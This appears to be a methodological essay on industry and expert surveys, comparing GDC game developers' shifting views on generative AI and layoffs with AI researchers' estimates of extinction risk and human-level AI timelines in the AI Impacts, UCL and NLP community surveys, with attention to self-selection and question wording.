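The State of the Game Industry survey comes from the organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a San Francisco trade event owned by the events company Informa. Omdia, a research company, helps analyse the answers. Anyone in the trade can choose to take part. According to GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025), most respondents tend to be people who attend the conference. In the next edition, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January 2026, 55% of respondents had attended the conference in the past ten years and 40% had never attended it or any event around it.

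People who download the November 2026 edition of GDC's *State of the Game Industry* can agree to let Omdia contact them about future surveys, so some later respondents will probably already follow the survey. GDC has printed margins of error of two or three percentage points, which don't account for self-selection.

The table shows what respondents thought of generative AI's impact on the industry. The 2024 figures come from GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry*, and the November 2026 figures come from PocketGamer.biz's *GDC survey*.

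| Edition | Respondents | Negative | Mixed | Positive | Remainder | Living in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 3,000 | 18% | 57% | 21% | 4% | not given (North America: 62%) |
| 2025 | over 3,000 | 30% | 51% | 13% | 6% | 58% |
| January 2026 | over 2,300 | 52% | 30% | 7% | 11% | 54% |
| November 2026 | over 2,600 | 55% | 35% | 8% | 2% | 63% |

### What else changed between editions

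In 2024 GDC asked for a forecast, the impact generative AI "will have", but from 2025 it asked what impact the technology "is having". It's hard to say which way this change pushed the answers, since someone could expect harm later without having seen any yet. But the share who were very concerned about the ethics of generative AI also rose, from 42% to 51%, so at least some of the 12-point increase between 2024 and 2025 was probably real.

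The larger jump, from 30% to 52%, coincided with a redesign of the survey. GDC hired a consultant, changed its survey platform and began to tailor questions to each person's job, country and employment status, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views, unionization* (2026). It also tried harder to include marketers, executives and investors. GDC warned that these changes made comparisons with earlier years difficult, and that reliable ones would not be possible until 2027. It still charted the AI results from 2024 to 2026, and its press release (GDC, 2026) presented them under a heading that included the phrase "new low".

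*GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that GDC collected 12% more responses for November 2026 and tried to make the sample more global. The US share still rose by nine points.

The negative, mixed and positive shares could all rise between January and November 2026 because the "remainder" column fell from 11% to 2%. In 2024 the remainder consisted of people who expected no impact or did not know, and the January 2026 remainder presumably had similar reasons. Among people who gave one of the other three answers, the negative share was 19% in 2024, 32% in 2025, 58% in January 2026 and 56% in November, so by this measure opinion of AI improved slightly during 2026.

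### Whether more Americans explain the rise

The US share rose by nine points between January and November 2026, so the composition effect on the negative share is

0.09 × (negative share among Americans − negative share among everyone else)

If the share with a negative view of AI were 30 points higher among Americans than among everyone else, the extra Americans would add 2.7 points, nearly all of the rise from 52% to 55%. But a total of 55% would then require about 66% of Americans and 36% of everyone else to be negative, a very wide gap. The January report breaks down opinion on AI by job but not by country, so the nearest evidence is on other questions. GamesRadar+ (2026) reports that 44% of November's respondents outside the US used generative AI at work, against 40% overall. That implies about 38% in the US, a gap of only six points. If the gap in opinion were ten points, the extra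 Americans would account for 0.9 points of the rise.

The three-point rise could also be chance, since even two random samples of this size would often differ by two points, and occasionally by three, with no change in opinion. Given the larger US share, the shrinking remainder and sampling error, there is little reason to think that game developers turned further against AI during 2026.

Changes in the US share of respondents would explain little of the rise in the negative share since 2024. The 2024 report gives no US share, but 62% of respondents lived in North America, and the US and Canada together accounted for 64% in 2025 and 62% in January 2026. The US share in 2024 was therefore probably around 55%. An increase of eight points since then, with the same 30-point gap between US and other respondents, would explain 2.4 points of a 37-point rise. Between 2025 and January 2026, the negative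 share rose by 22 points while the US share fell by four, which would have lowered the negative share by 1.2 points with a 30-point gap.

### A decomposition with published figures

For layoffs, the gap between American and other respondents can be calculated. VGC's *One in three games industry professionals surveyed by GDC were laid off* gives the share of respondents who had lost a job in the previous two years. It rose from 28% in January 2026 to 34% in November, and from 33% to 39% among Americans. Given the US shares of the sample, the share among other respondents must have risen from about 22% to about 26%.

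The gap between Americans and others therefore averaged about 12 points. GDC's larger share of American respondents inflated the rise in layoffs by 0.09 × 12, or 1.1 points, which is about a fifth. The other 4.9 points come from higher figures within each group.

That calculation adjusts only for country. GDC noted that people affected by layoffs had probably been more likely to take part in November. If they were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share would be 34 / (34 + 2 × 66), or about 20%. Some of November's other figures would fit this explanation. Haddick reports in *Over A Third Of Game Developers Have Lost A Job* that only 50% of American respondents had full-time jobs, nine points fewer than before. VGC's breakdown of the dates implies that about 23% of all respondents had lost a job within the past year, up from 17% in January. Yet the share whose company had made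 layoffs in that time hardly changed, from 50% to 49%. Companies may have laid off more of their staff, or a larger share of the people they laid off may have answered the survey.

There is less sign of such an influx when opinion of AI fell most. In the 2025 edition, 11% of respondents had lost a job in the previous year. In January 2026, 11% said their most recent layoff was one to two years earlier, roughly the same period. This check is similar to asking poll respondents how they voted last time, but it is rough because anyone laid off in both years would count only under the later one.

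An influx of developers who had lost their jobs also might not change the AI result much. In 2025 GDC found that they were no more likely than others to have concerns about generative AI. That may have changed since, but even if they are now 20 points more negative than other developers, the rise in their share from 28% to 34% would add only 1.2 points to the negative total.

### Artists, programmers and business staff

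Opinion of AI varies widely by job. In January 2026, 64% of visual and technical artists were negative, as were 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. These groups made up 55% of the sample, and 62% of them were negative. Since 52% of all respondents were negative, the share among everyone else must have been about 40%.

GDC did not publish the negative share for executives or business operations staff, but it reported that 19% of each group were positive and that both were more likely than respondents overall to see a mixed impact. Since 30% of all respondents chose "mixed", fewer than 51% of each group must have been negative. Adding such people to a survey lowers the negative share. If a tenth of the January sample were newcomers from the business side, and 35% of them were negative, then 54% of the rest were negative, and widening the survey understated the rise by two points.

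The share of respondents in business roles may not have grown. In 2024, 20% of respondents selected business and finance as a job role and 13% selected community, marketing and public relations, and the 2025 figures were almost the same. Those editions let people select several roles, so the owner of a two-person studio might have chosen both design and business. In January 2026 the survey put each respondent in a single role, and business, operations and marketing together made up at most about 13%.

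A shift in the opposite direction, towards artists, designers and programmers, can explain at most about five points of the 22-point jump. In 2025, 35% of respondents ticked game design, so at least that many did one of these jobs. If nobody else did, and every group had already held its January 2026 opinions, the negative share in 2025 would have been between 47% and 48%, rather than the actual 30%. The five-point limit assumes that people who ticked design in 2025 would still have counted as designers a year later.

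A fall in the share of solo developers may also have contributed to the rise in negative views. In 2025, 21% of respondents worked alone, but in January 2026 only 8% identified as solo developers. Developers at independent studios were the heaviest users of generative AI in 2024, so people who work alone may also view it more favorably. If they were 20 points less negative than others, the 13-point drop in their share would raise the overall negative share by 2.6 points. Subtracting this and the full five points for job roles still leaves about 15 of the 22 points.

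### Whether critics became keener to answer

None of these adjustments corrects for people who answered because they dislike AI. If nobody changed their mind between 2025 and January 2026, critics' willingness to answer, relative to everyone else's, would have to increase 2.5-fold for the negative share to rise from 30% to 52%. Explaining the rise from 18% in 2024 to 55% in November 2026 in the same way would require a 5.6-fold increase. Increases that large seem unlikely in a survey that also covers layoffs, game engines, funding and unions, and that people have many other reasons to fill in.

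The figures for AI use support the same conclusion. In both 2025 and January 2026, 36% of respondents used generative AI themselves. If many more people who refuse to use it had answered the survey, that share should have fallen, unless use was rising among everyone else. Most of the rise since 2024 probably reflects a real change of opinion among the kind of people who answer GDC surveys, but the exact size of that change is unknown.

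GDC could settle much of this by using data it already holds to publish a table of opinion on AI by country, job and employment status for each edition. Anyone could then recalculate the series with a constant mix of respondents. The table would not show whether critics within each group had become more willing to respond. To find that out, GDC would need to survey the same people in successive editions, and Omdia already has contact details for some volunteers.

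The November survey does not measure the views of game developers worldwide. VGC reports that only 6% of its respondents, about 160 people, came from East, South and Southeast Asia, most of them from Japan. It also cites the investor Amir Satvat, who estimates that the industry employs about 750,000 people and says outsiders undercount it because they overlook China. Weighting cannot recover the views of Chinese developers from a sample with so few of them. Satvat believes that jobs are moving out of North America. If he is right, the sample became more American as the industry became less American, and the effect of the change in the sample should be removed from the results.

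### What earlier editions expected

The survey contains few checkable predictions, and most of those are about layoffs. In early 2024, 56% of respondents were at least slightly concerned that their company would make layoffs within a year, including 30% who were "somewhat" or "very" concerned. In the 2025 edition, layoffs had affected 41%, either directly or through their company. Respondents would seem too pessimistic if any level of concern counted as predicting layoffs, but too optimistic if only the stronger answers did. Because they rated their concern rather than the likelihood of layoffs, their answers can't be scored as forecasts.

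In the January 2026 edition, 23% of employed respondents expected layoffs at their company in the next 12 months, 47% did not and 30% were unsure. In November, 49% of respondents reported layoffs at their company in the past year. Counting half of the unsure as a "yes" gives a forecast of 38%, 11 points too low. Some of that gap may be due to who answered in November. If people who had lost a job in the past year were twice as likely to respond as others, the corrected figure would be about 42%. Even then, respondents look a little too optimistic about their own employers.

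An outside expert's forecast was no more accurate, at least for the people in the sample. In the 2024 report, Omdia's research director, Dom Tait, expected steady growth in the games market to bring "a more stable picture for employment levels in future". The share of respondents who had lost a job in the previous year then rose from 7% in that edition to 11%, 17% and about 23%. PC Gamer's *One third of US games industry workers were laid off* (2026) reports that Microsoft alone cut more than 9,000 jobs in 2025 while shrinking its games division. Yet Satvat argues that the industry has more employees worldwide than in 2022. If so, Tait's forecast may have been reasonable for the industry but wrong for the mostly Western developers who answer the survey.

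Virtual reality allows a smaller test of developers' forecasts. In 2025, 18% of developers in virtual and augmented reality said that their next game would be on Apple's headset platform. In January 2026, about a tenth (around ten people out of 94) had used it for their most recent project. The shortfall is weak evidence against the forecasts because the sample is small and a game can take longer than a year to make.

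The survey's longer series on virtual reality shows why its trends need to be read carefully. The share of respondents who had worked on virtual or augmented reality games was 42% in 2022, 38% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and then 8% in January 2026. The last drop comes mainly from a new question, which counted only work done in the past year. If the earlier editions all counted anyone who had ever done such work, as the 2025 edition did, the share could not have fallen among the same people, so the earlier decline must have come from a change in who answered. Anyone who took that decline as a sign of trouble for virtual reality would still have been right. Meta has since cut hundreds of jobs in the division that made its virtual reality games, after losses of around $80 billion, according to Sims (2026), in *One-third of game industry workers were affected by layoffs in 2025*.

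Studios' interest in blockchain games, which let players own and trade items through the technology behind cryptocurrencies, led to little adoption. In 2023, 27% of respondents said their studio was interested in blockchain. A year later, that share had fallen to 17%, and only 2% said their studio was using it. Another 4% said theirs had tried it and stopped.

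## Large surveys of AI researchers: AI Impacts and University College London

GDC has no list of everyone who makes games, so it surveys whoever volunteers. AI researchers are easier to list because they put their names, and often their email addresses, on their papers. Since 2016, AI Impacts has used such lists to ask researchers when machines will outperform people at every task and how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) wrote to a much larger group and asked what one thing worried them most about AI.

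The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of human extinction, or of something about as bad, at 5%. Only about 3% of UCL's respondents named existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, as their main worry. Each team has criticised the other's methods, but most of the gap probably arises because AI Impacts asked how likely such an outcome was, while UCL asked what worried respondents most.

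### Whom AI Impacts invited

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail. In 2022, the researchers invited a random half of the previous year's authors because they shared their address list with another survey. In total, 738 people responded, a rate of 17%.

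For 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal and invited everyone they could reach. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses no longer worked. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question. That is 15% of those with working addresses and 13% of all the names collected. The 2016 response rate was "somewhat higher", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published in October 2025.

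Payment and reminders raised the response rate in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for completing the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. In 2022, only 8% or 9% of those invited had responded before the reminders went out.

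The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

AI Impacts also ran a fourth wave in 2024. In October 2025 it said the results were coming soon, but it still listed none on its blog in January 2026.

The full questionnaire would have taken too long, so most questions went to a random subset of the respondents. For example, each person was asked about four of the 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, and each task still received around 250 estimates. Random assignment also lets the organisers test several wordings of the same question, because the groups that see them differ only by chance.

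This design has caused confusion. One question about extinction has 655 answers because about three-quarters of respondents saw a different wording, but a reader might conclude that they refused to answer. AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. Splitting the sample widens the margin of error, which is a little under four percentage points for 655 answers. Random assignment makes each group representative of the people who took the survey, but it doesn't make those people representative of the field.

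### The answers on extinction

The table gives the 2023 results for the three wordings and for a broader question that went to everyone. For the broader question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The exact figures for the three wordings come from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

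| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

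On the first wording, the mean (16%) is three times the median (5%) because a minority gave high numbers. Half of the 1,321 respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged between 27% and 32%. Both figures are accurate summaries of the risk AI researchers see, but neither shows how much they disagree.

The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second probability in the table should not exceed the first, but it does. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. This may be because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

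The mean in the last row is also oddly low, at 9% against about 17% for the other three wordings combined. Extinction or permanent disempowerment would presumably count as extremely bad, and the question assumed that HLMI exists, which should if anything raise the risk. A likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents had to split 100% among five outcomes, which left less for each. The medians hardly differed, so the median is safer to cite.

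It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about other catastrophes and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

### Whether unworried researchers stayed away

Some critics suspect that researchers who think the subject is silly ignored the survey, leaving the worried ones to answer. A modest difference in response rates would be enough to change the median. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be half, and if the gap were any larger, the true median would be below 5%.

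Other conclusions are much harder to overturn. If people who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as others, their true share would be 23% instead of 38%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17%. People who gave at least 5% would have to be 12 times as likely to answer as others for their true share to be one in ten. The checks that AI Impacts offers therefore need to rule out both a huge bias and a modest one.

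The vague invitation helps mainly with the first. People who would have refused a survey about extinction had little reason to refuse one about AI progress. In 2022 the organisers also tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. They saw no systematic difference in response, though AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. Even a neutral phrase like "the future of AI progress" appeals more to people who enjoy thinking about the future, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

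There is some direct evidence that people refused on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined could say why. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would still be 53% if the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, so the median would not fall below 5%.

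The organisers also looked up public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People outside industry were therefore at least one and a half times as likely to answer as people in industry. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The survey therefore has too many academics, men and less-cited authors.

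These imbalances matter little for the results because the groups mostly think alike. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as among all respondents. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10%, and expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others did. Raising their share to match the field would slightly increase the overall level of concern and make the HLMI date roughly a year earlier.

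Answers do differ by one measure of seniority, which is time in the field. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, ten percentage points lower than among all respondents. If these veterans were also less willing to answer, the survey would slightly overstate researchers' worry.

Like reweighting, the comparison covers only traits that the organisers can observe, and a non-respondent's opinion of AI risk is rarely one of them.

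AI Impacts puts considerable weight on how few people quit after starting the survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace argues that if questions about extinction put people off, many would have quit when they reached them. The low rates of quitting and skipping do rule out much bias from skipped questions. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would stay at 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped had been among the least worried.

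But it is weaker evidence about people who never began. Respondents expecting $50 had a reason to continue through questions they disliked, while people deleting the invitation did not. A further 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages, and the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, putting the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since most people who close a survey are probably just busy.

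The argument from completion is also much weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey. Among those who answered the question on HLMI's impact, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. This drop may not mean that researchers became less worried, because only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question. If the other 179 would all have given less than 10%, the share for all 2022 respondents would have been 36%, slightly lower than in 2023.

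The most useful check is to look at respondents with little prior interest. Those who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Only 10% of respondents chose "a great deal", so people who work on AI safety were at most a small part of the sample, and removing them would not change the median.

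This rules out a few committed activists having produced the result. It can't show that respondents who had thought little about the subject resemble non-respondents who had also thought little about it. Some of these respondents may also have answered casually, using 5% to mean "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a fair point about very small probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish a considered 5% from a casual one.

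Together, the checks make it very unlikely that only a fringe of the field is concerned about extinction. They do not rule out a modest bias that would push the median to 3% or 4%. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people far more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently. Comparing the paid and unpaid pilot groups would be an easy first attempt, but each group had only about a thousand invitations, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference.

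### Whether new venues moved the HLMI date

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, so a different mix of researchers might explain the larger change.

The date is calculated from an average of all the forecasts and is not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Such choices can change the date slightly even within one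 team. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning.

Adding new venues explains almost none of the 13-year change in the HLMI date. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their date differed from the other participants' by a quarter of a year. Including the other 42% therefore moved the overall date by roughly 0.42 × 0.25 years, or about five weeks. The new venues would account for the whole change only if their researchers expected HLMI about 31 years sooner than the rest.

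A different mix of countries can't fully explain it either. The gap between people educated in Asia and everyone else was 11 years, so even a switch from a sample with nobody educated in Asia to one with everybody educated there would not produce a 13-year change.

The wording of the question has larger effects than either. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave 2116. These differences are good reasons to distrust any single date, but they can't explain the change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same wordings in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 answers about tasks, 34 years, was sooner than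 the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

That leaves two explanations. Researchers may have changed their minds after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, or the excitement may have made people who expected rapid progress more likely to respond. Comparing two separate samples cannot show which is right, just as two separate polls could not show whether voters had deserted Obama. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, but for 11 of them it moved later. If more people who expected rapid progress had responded, the dates for more of the tasks would probably have moved earlier. A change of mind about HLMI therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the 13-year shift, though the new date may be no more accurate than the old one.

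### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, started from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or alongside formal publication. The papers had 165,226 different authors. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take the survey. It offered no payment and sent two reminders.

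The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The next table compares the two surveys.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses only) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

On any of these measures, AI Impacts persuaded more than twice as large a share of its list.

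UCL's list is also broader, including scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and another fifth said "somewhat". As in the AI Impacts survey, most respondents were academics, with 77% working at universities or research organisations.

A total of 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher read about a tenth of the answers and drew up categories, which the team refined and then applied to the rest. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this by hand after automated sorting gave disappointing results. Each answer could be placed in up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).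 Existential risk was a category for 3.4% of the answers, or about 126 people.

The extinction figure looks smaller because the UCL survey counts related concerns separately. "Alignment and control", meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control, accounts for 4.0%, and "disempowerment" for another 1.0%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. AI Impacts' questions combine extinction, disempowerment and loss of control, so the closest match in the UCL data is the sum of the three categories, at most 8.4%. The share may be lower, since one answer can count in several categories, and not everyone worried about control has extinction in mind.

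### Question format and the choice of respondents

A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here and the researcher may regard it as certain to get worse. Researchers answer one question by estimating how likely an event is, and the other by naming the problem that comes to mind first. Even if every AI researcher put the risk of extinction at exactly 5%, the share who named it as their top worry could be anything from zero to 100%.

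AI Impacts' own data show how much the question format matters. The same survey included a question closer to UCL's, in which 1,345 people rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among the top five. So a sample that gave a median of 5% for extinction also ranked misinformation above such a catastrophe, much as UCL's respondents did, and this pattern doesn't require any difference between the two samples.

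AI Impacts also gave respondents a list that included extinction and required a number for it, which can draw out concern that hardly existed before the question. UCL asked an open question, so it recorded concern about extinction only from people who thought of it themselves and ranked it above everything else. That misses real concern that comes second or third. In its question about HLMI's long-run impact, AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that very advanced AI will exist, which UCL did not. This difference probably matters, because about 5% of UCL's respondents who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

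Differences in who answered could still explain part of the gap, but not a large part. Even under generous assumptions about the sample, existential risk is the top worry of only a small minority. If none of the quarter of UCL's respondents whose jobs do not mostly involve AI named existential risk, its share among the rest would be 4.5%. If people whose main worry is existential risk were only a third as likely as everyone else to answer UCL's survey, their true share would be about 10%.

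According to the AI Impacts preprint, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If these are the people who would name existential risk first, the two surveys are not far apart, since between 3.4% and 8.4% did so in the University College London survey. The difference could come from the sample or the format, or some people who see a 25% risk may still worry more about something nearer.

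An experiment could replace this guesswork. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, so it could ask half of its respondents UCL's open question before any question about extinction, and UCL could ask some of its respondents for a probability. Comparing formats within one survey would then measure the effect of format, and comparing the two surveys on an identical question would measure the effect of who answered.

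### What each team says about the other

In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares the surveys and judges UCL's to be weaker in most important respects. It says that UCL's survey had a 4% response rate, reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, did not clearly explain how it chose whom to survey, and excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The 2026 paper states which papers the list came from and how many authors the team invited, so the selection is now fairly transparent, although the paper calls its method "purposive, convenience sampling". It also says that the analysis kept only completed surveys with a ticked consent form, which presumably explains the 1,058 exclusions. The response rate alone is not evidence of bias. But AI Impacts looked up hundreds of people who did not respond and compared them with those who did.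 UCL reports no such comparison, so it is harder to judge who is missing from its sample.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to AI Impacts' questions than to its sample. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for them to describe risk in their own terms. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They respond directly to the FAQ only in a footnote, where they call it interesting and refer readers to it. Elsewhere they accept that some self-selection in their own survey is likely.

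AI Impacts partly shares the objection about privileged knowledge. Its papers say that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The charge that the survey hides uncertainty is harder to defend, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the papers report this prominently. UCL's point about framing is stronger, because a survey that uses the word "extinction" in its questions cannot show how much researchers think about extinction unprompted.

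The UCL team overreaches in the other direction when it presents the 3% as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Someone who names misuse as their top worry may also think an AI takeover quite possible, but the open question gives them no opportunity to say so. The surveys are good evidence that existential risk does not dominate researchers' concerns (the 3%) but that many of them do not dismiss it (the 5%).

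Both teams at least started from a list of authors and reported how many people they had invited. Readers need the same facts to interpret smaller polls, such as the one of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Even if those 103 had been a random sample of the whole field, the margin of error for an answer near 50% would be almost ten percentage points, and a worry that 3.4% of researchers share would appear in three or four answers. Self-selection could distort the results more than chance. Reporters who present the percentages from such a poll as what "AI researchers" think are assuming that neither problem affected the results.

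## Surveys within professional communities: NLP researchers and AAAI

Professional communities also survey themselves. The organisers know what their colleagues argue about and can often compare the answers with a membership list or publication record. In 2022, a group of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, asked colleagues to agree or disagree with 32 disputed statements about their field, one of them about catastrophe. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, published its community's views on whether current methods can lead to human-level AI. Both surveys relied on volunteers, but the NLP group published far more of the information readers need to judge how much this affected the results.

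### Whom the NLP survey reached

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for NLP. According to ACL's online archive, 6,323 people met this definition. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey, but the published results include only the 327 who met the definition, about 5% of the target population.

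The survey was open to anyone, so that 5% is not a response rate. The organisers emailed ACL's members, wrote personally to senior authors, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. They also promised $10 to charity for each respondent. Because the target population was defined by publications, we can at least tell how many people in it did not take part.

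Michael and colleagues compared their respondents with ACL's own statistics. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Women made up 25% of respondents, roughly their share of attendees at ACL's 2017 conference. Students were 35% of respondents and 53% of members, but that gap may not matter, since many student members have probably not published two papers yet.

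The sample probably also over-represents Twitter users. More respondents heard about the survey through Twitter (37%) than through any other channel, and about three-quarters either posted there or followed others. Michael and colleagues suspect that this skewed the sample more than almost anything else, but they had no figure for Twitter use among NLP researchers in general to compare with.

Americans were overrepresented enough to change a close result. Asked whether a model that learns only from text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51% of respondents said yes. Among Americans it was 61%, which implies about 37% among everyone else. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, as they do of ACL's members, about 46% of respondents would have said yes. This correction is rough because it treats everyone outside the US alike, and only about 26 respondents came from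 Asia and the Pacific.

### The catastrophe question

Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The four-point scale ran from "agree" to "disagree" with no neutral option, and respondents with even a slight leaning were told to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree". The 36% excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say.

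The statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some thought the comparison to all-out nuclear war was far too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably right for concern in general. But a researcher who sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a catastrophe could reasonably call it plausible, so the 36% can't be converted into a probability and compared with AI Impacts' median of 5%.

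Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data, the design and the uses. Someone with that view might disagree with the statement but still fear the disaster it describes. Agreeing with the statement also does not imply a belief that AI will escape human control, because a faulty warning system that sets off a nuclear exchange would fit the wording too.

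Respondents who did not expect NLP to do good in future were much more likely to share this worry (60%) than those who did (32%). Among women, 46% agreed, as did 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Michael and colleagues suggest that these two groups may be judging by the harm that existing systems have already done to them.

The imbalance between countries probably doesn't change the 36% figure much. If Americans and others differed on catastrophe as much as they did on language understanding, correcting the American share would move the result up or down by five or six points. Self-selection could distort it more. If people who found a catastrophe plausible were twice as likely to take part as people who did not, the true share would be about 22%, which is still a sizeable minority but not "a third of researchers".

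### Guesses about colleagues' opinions

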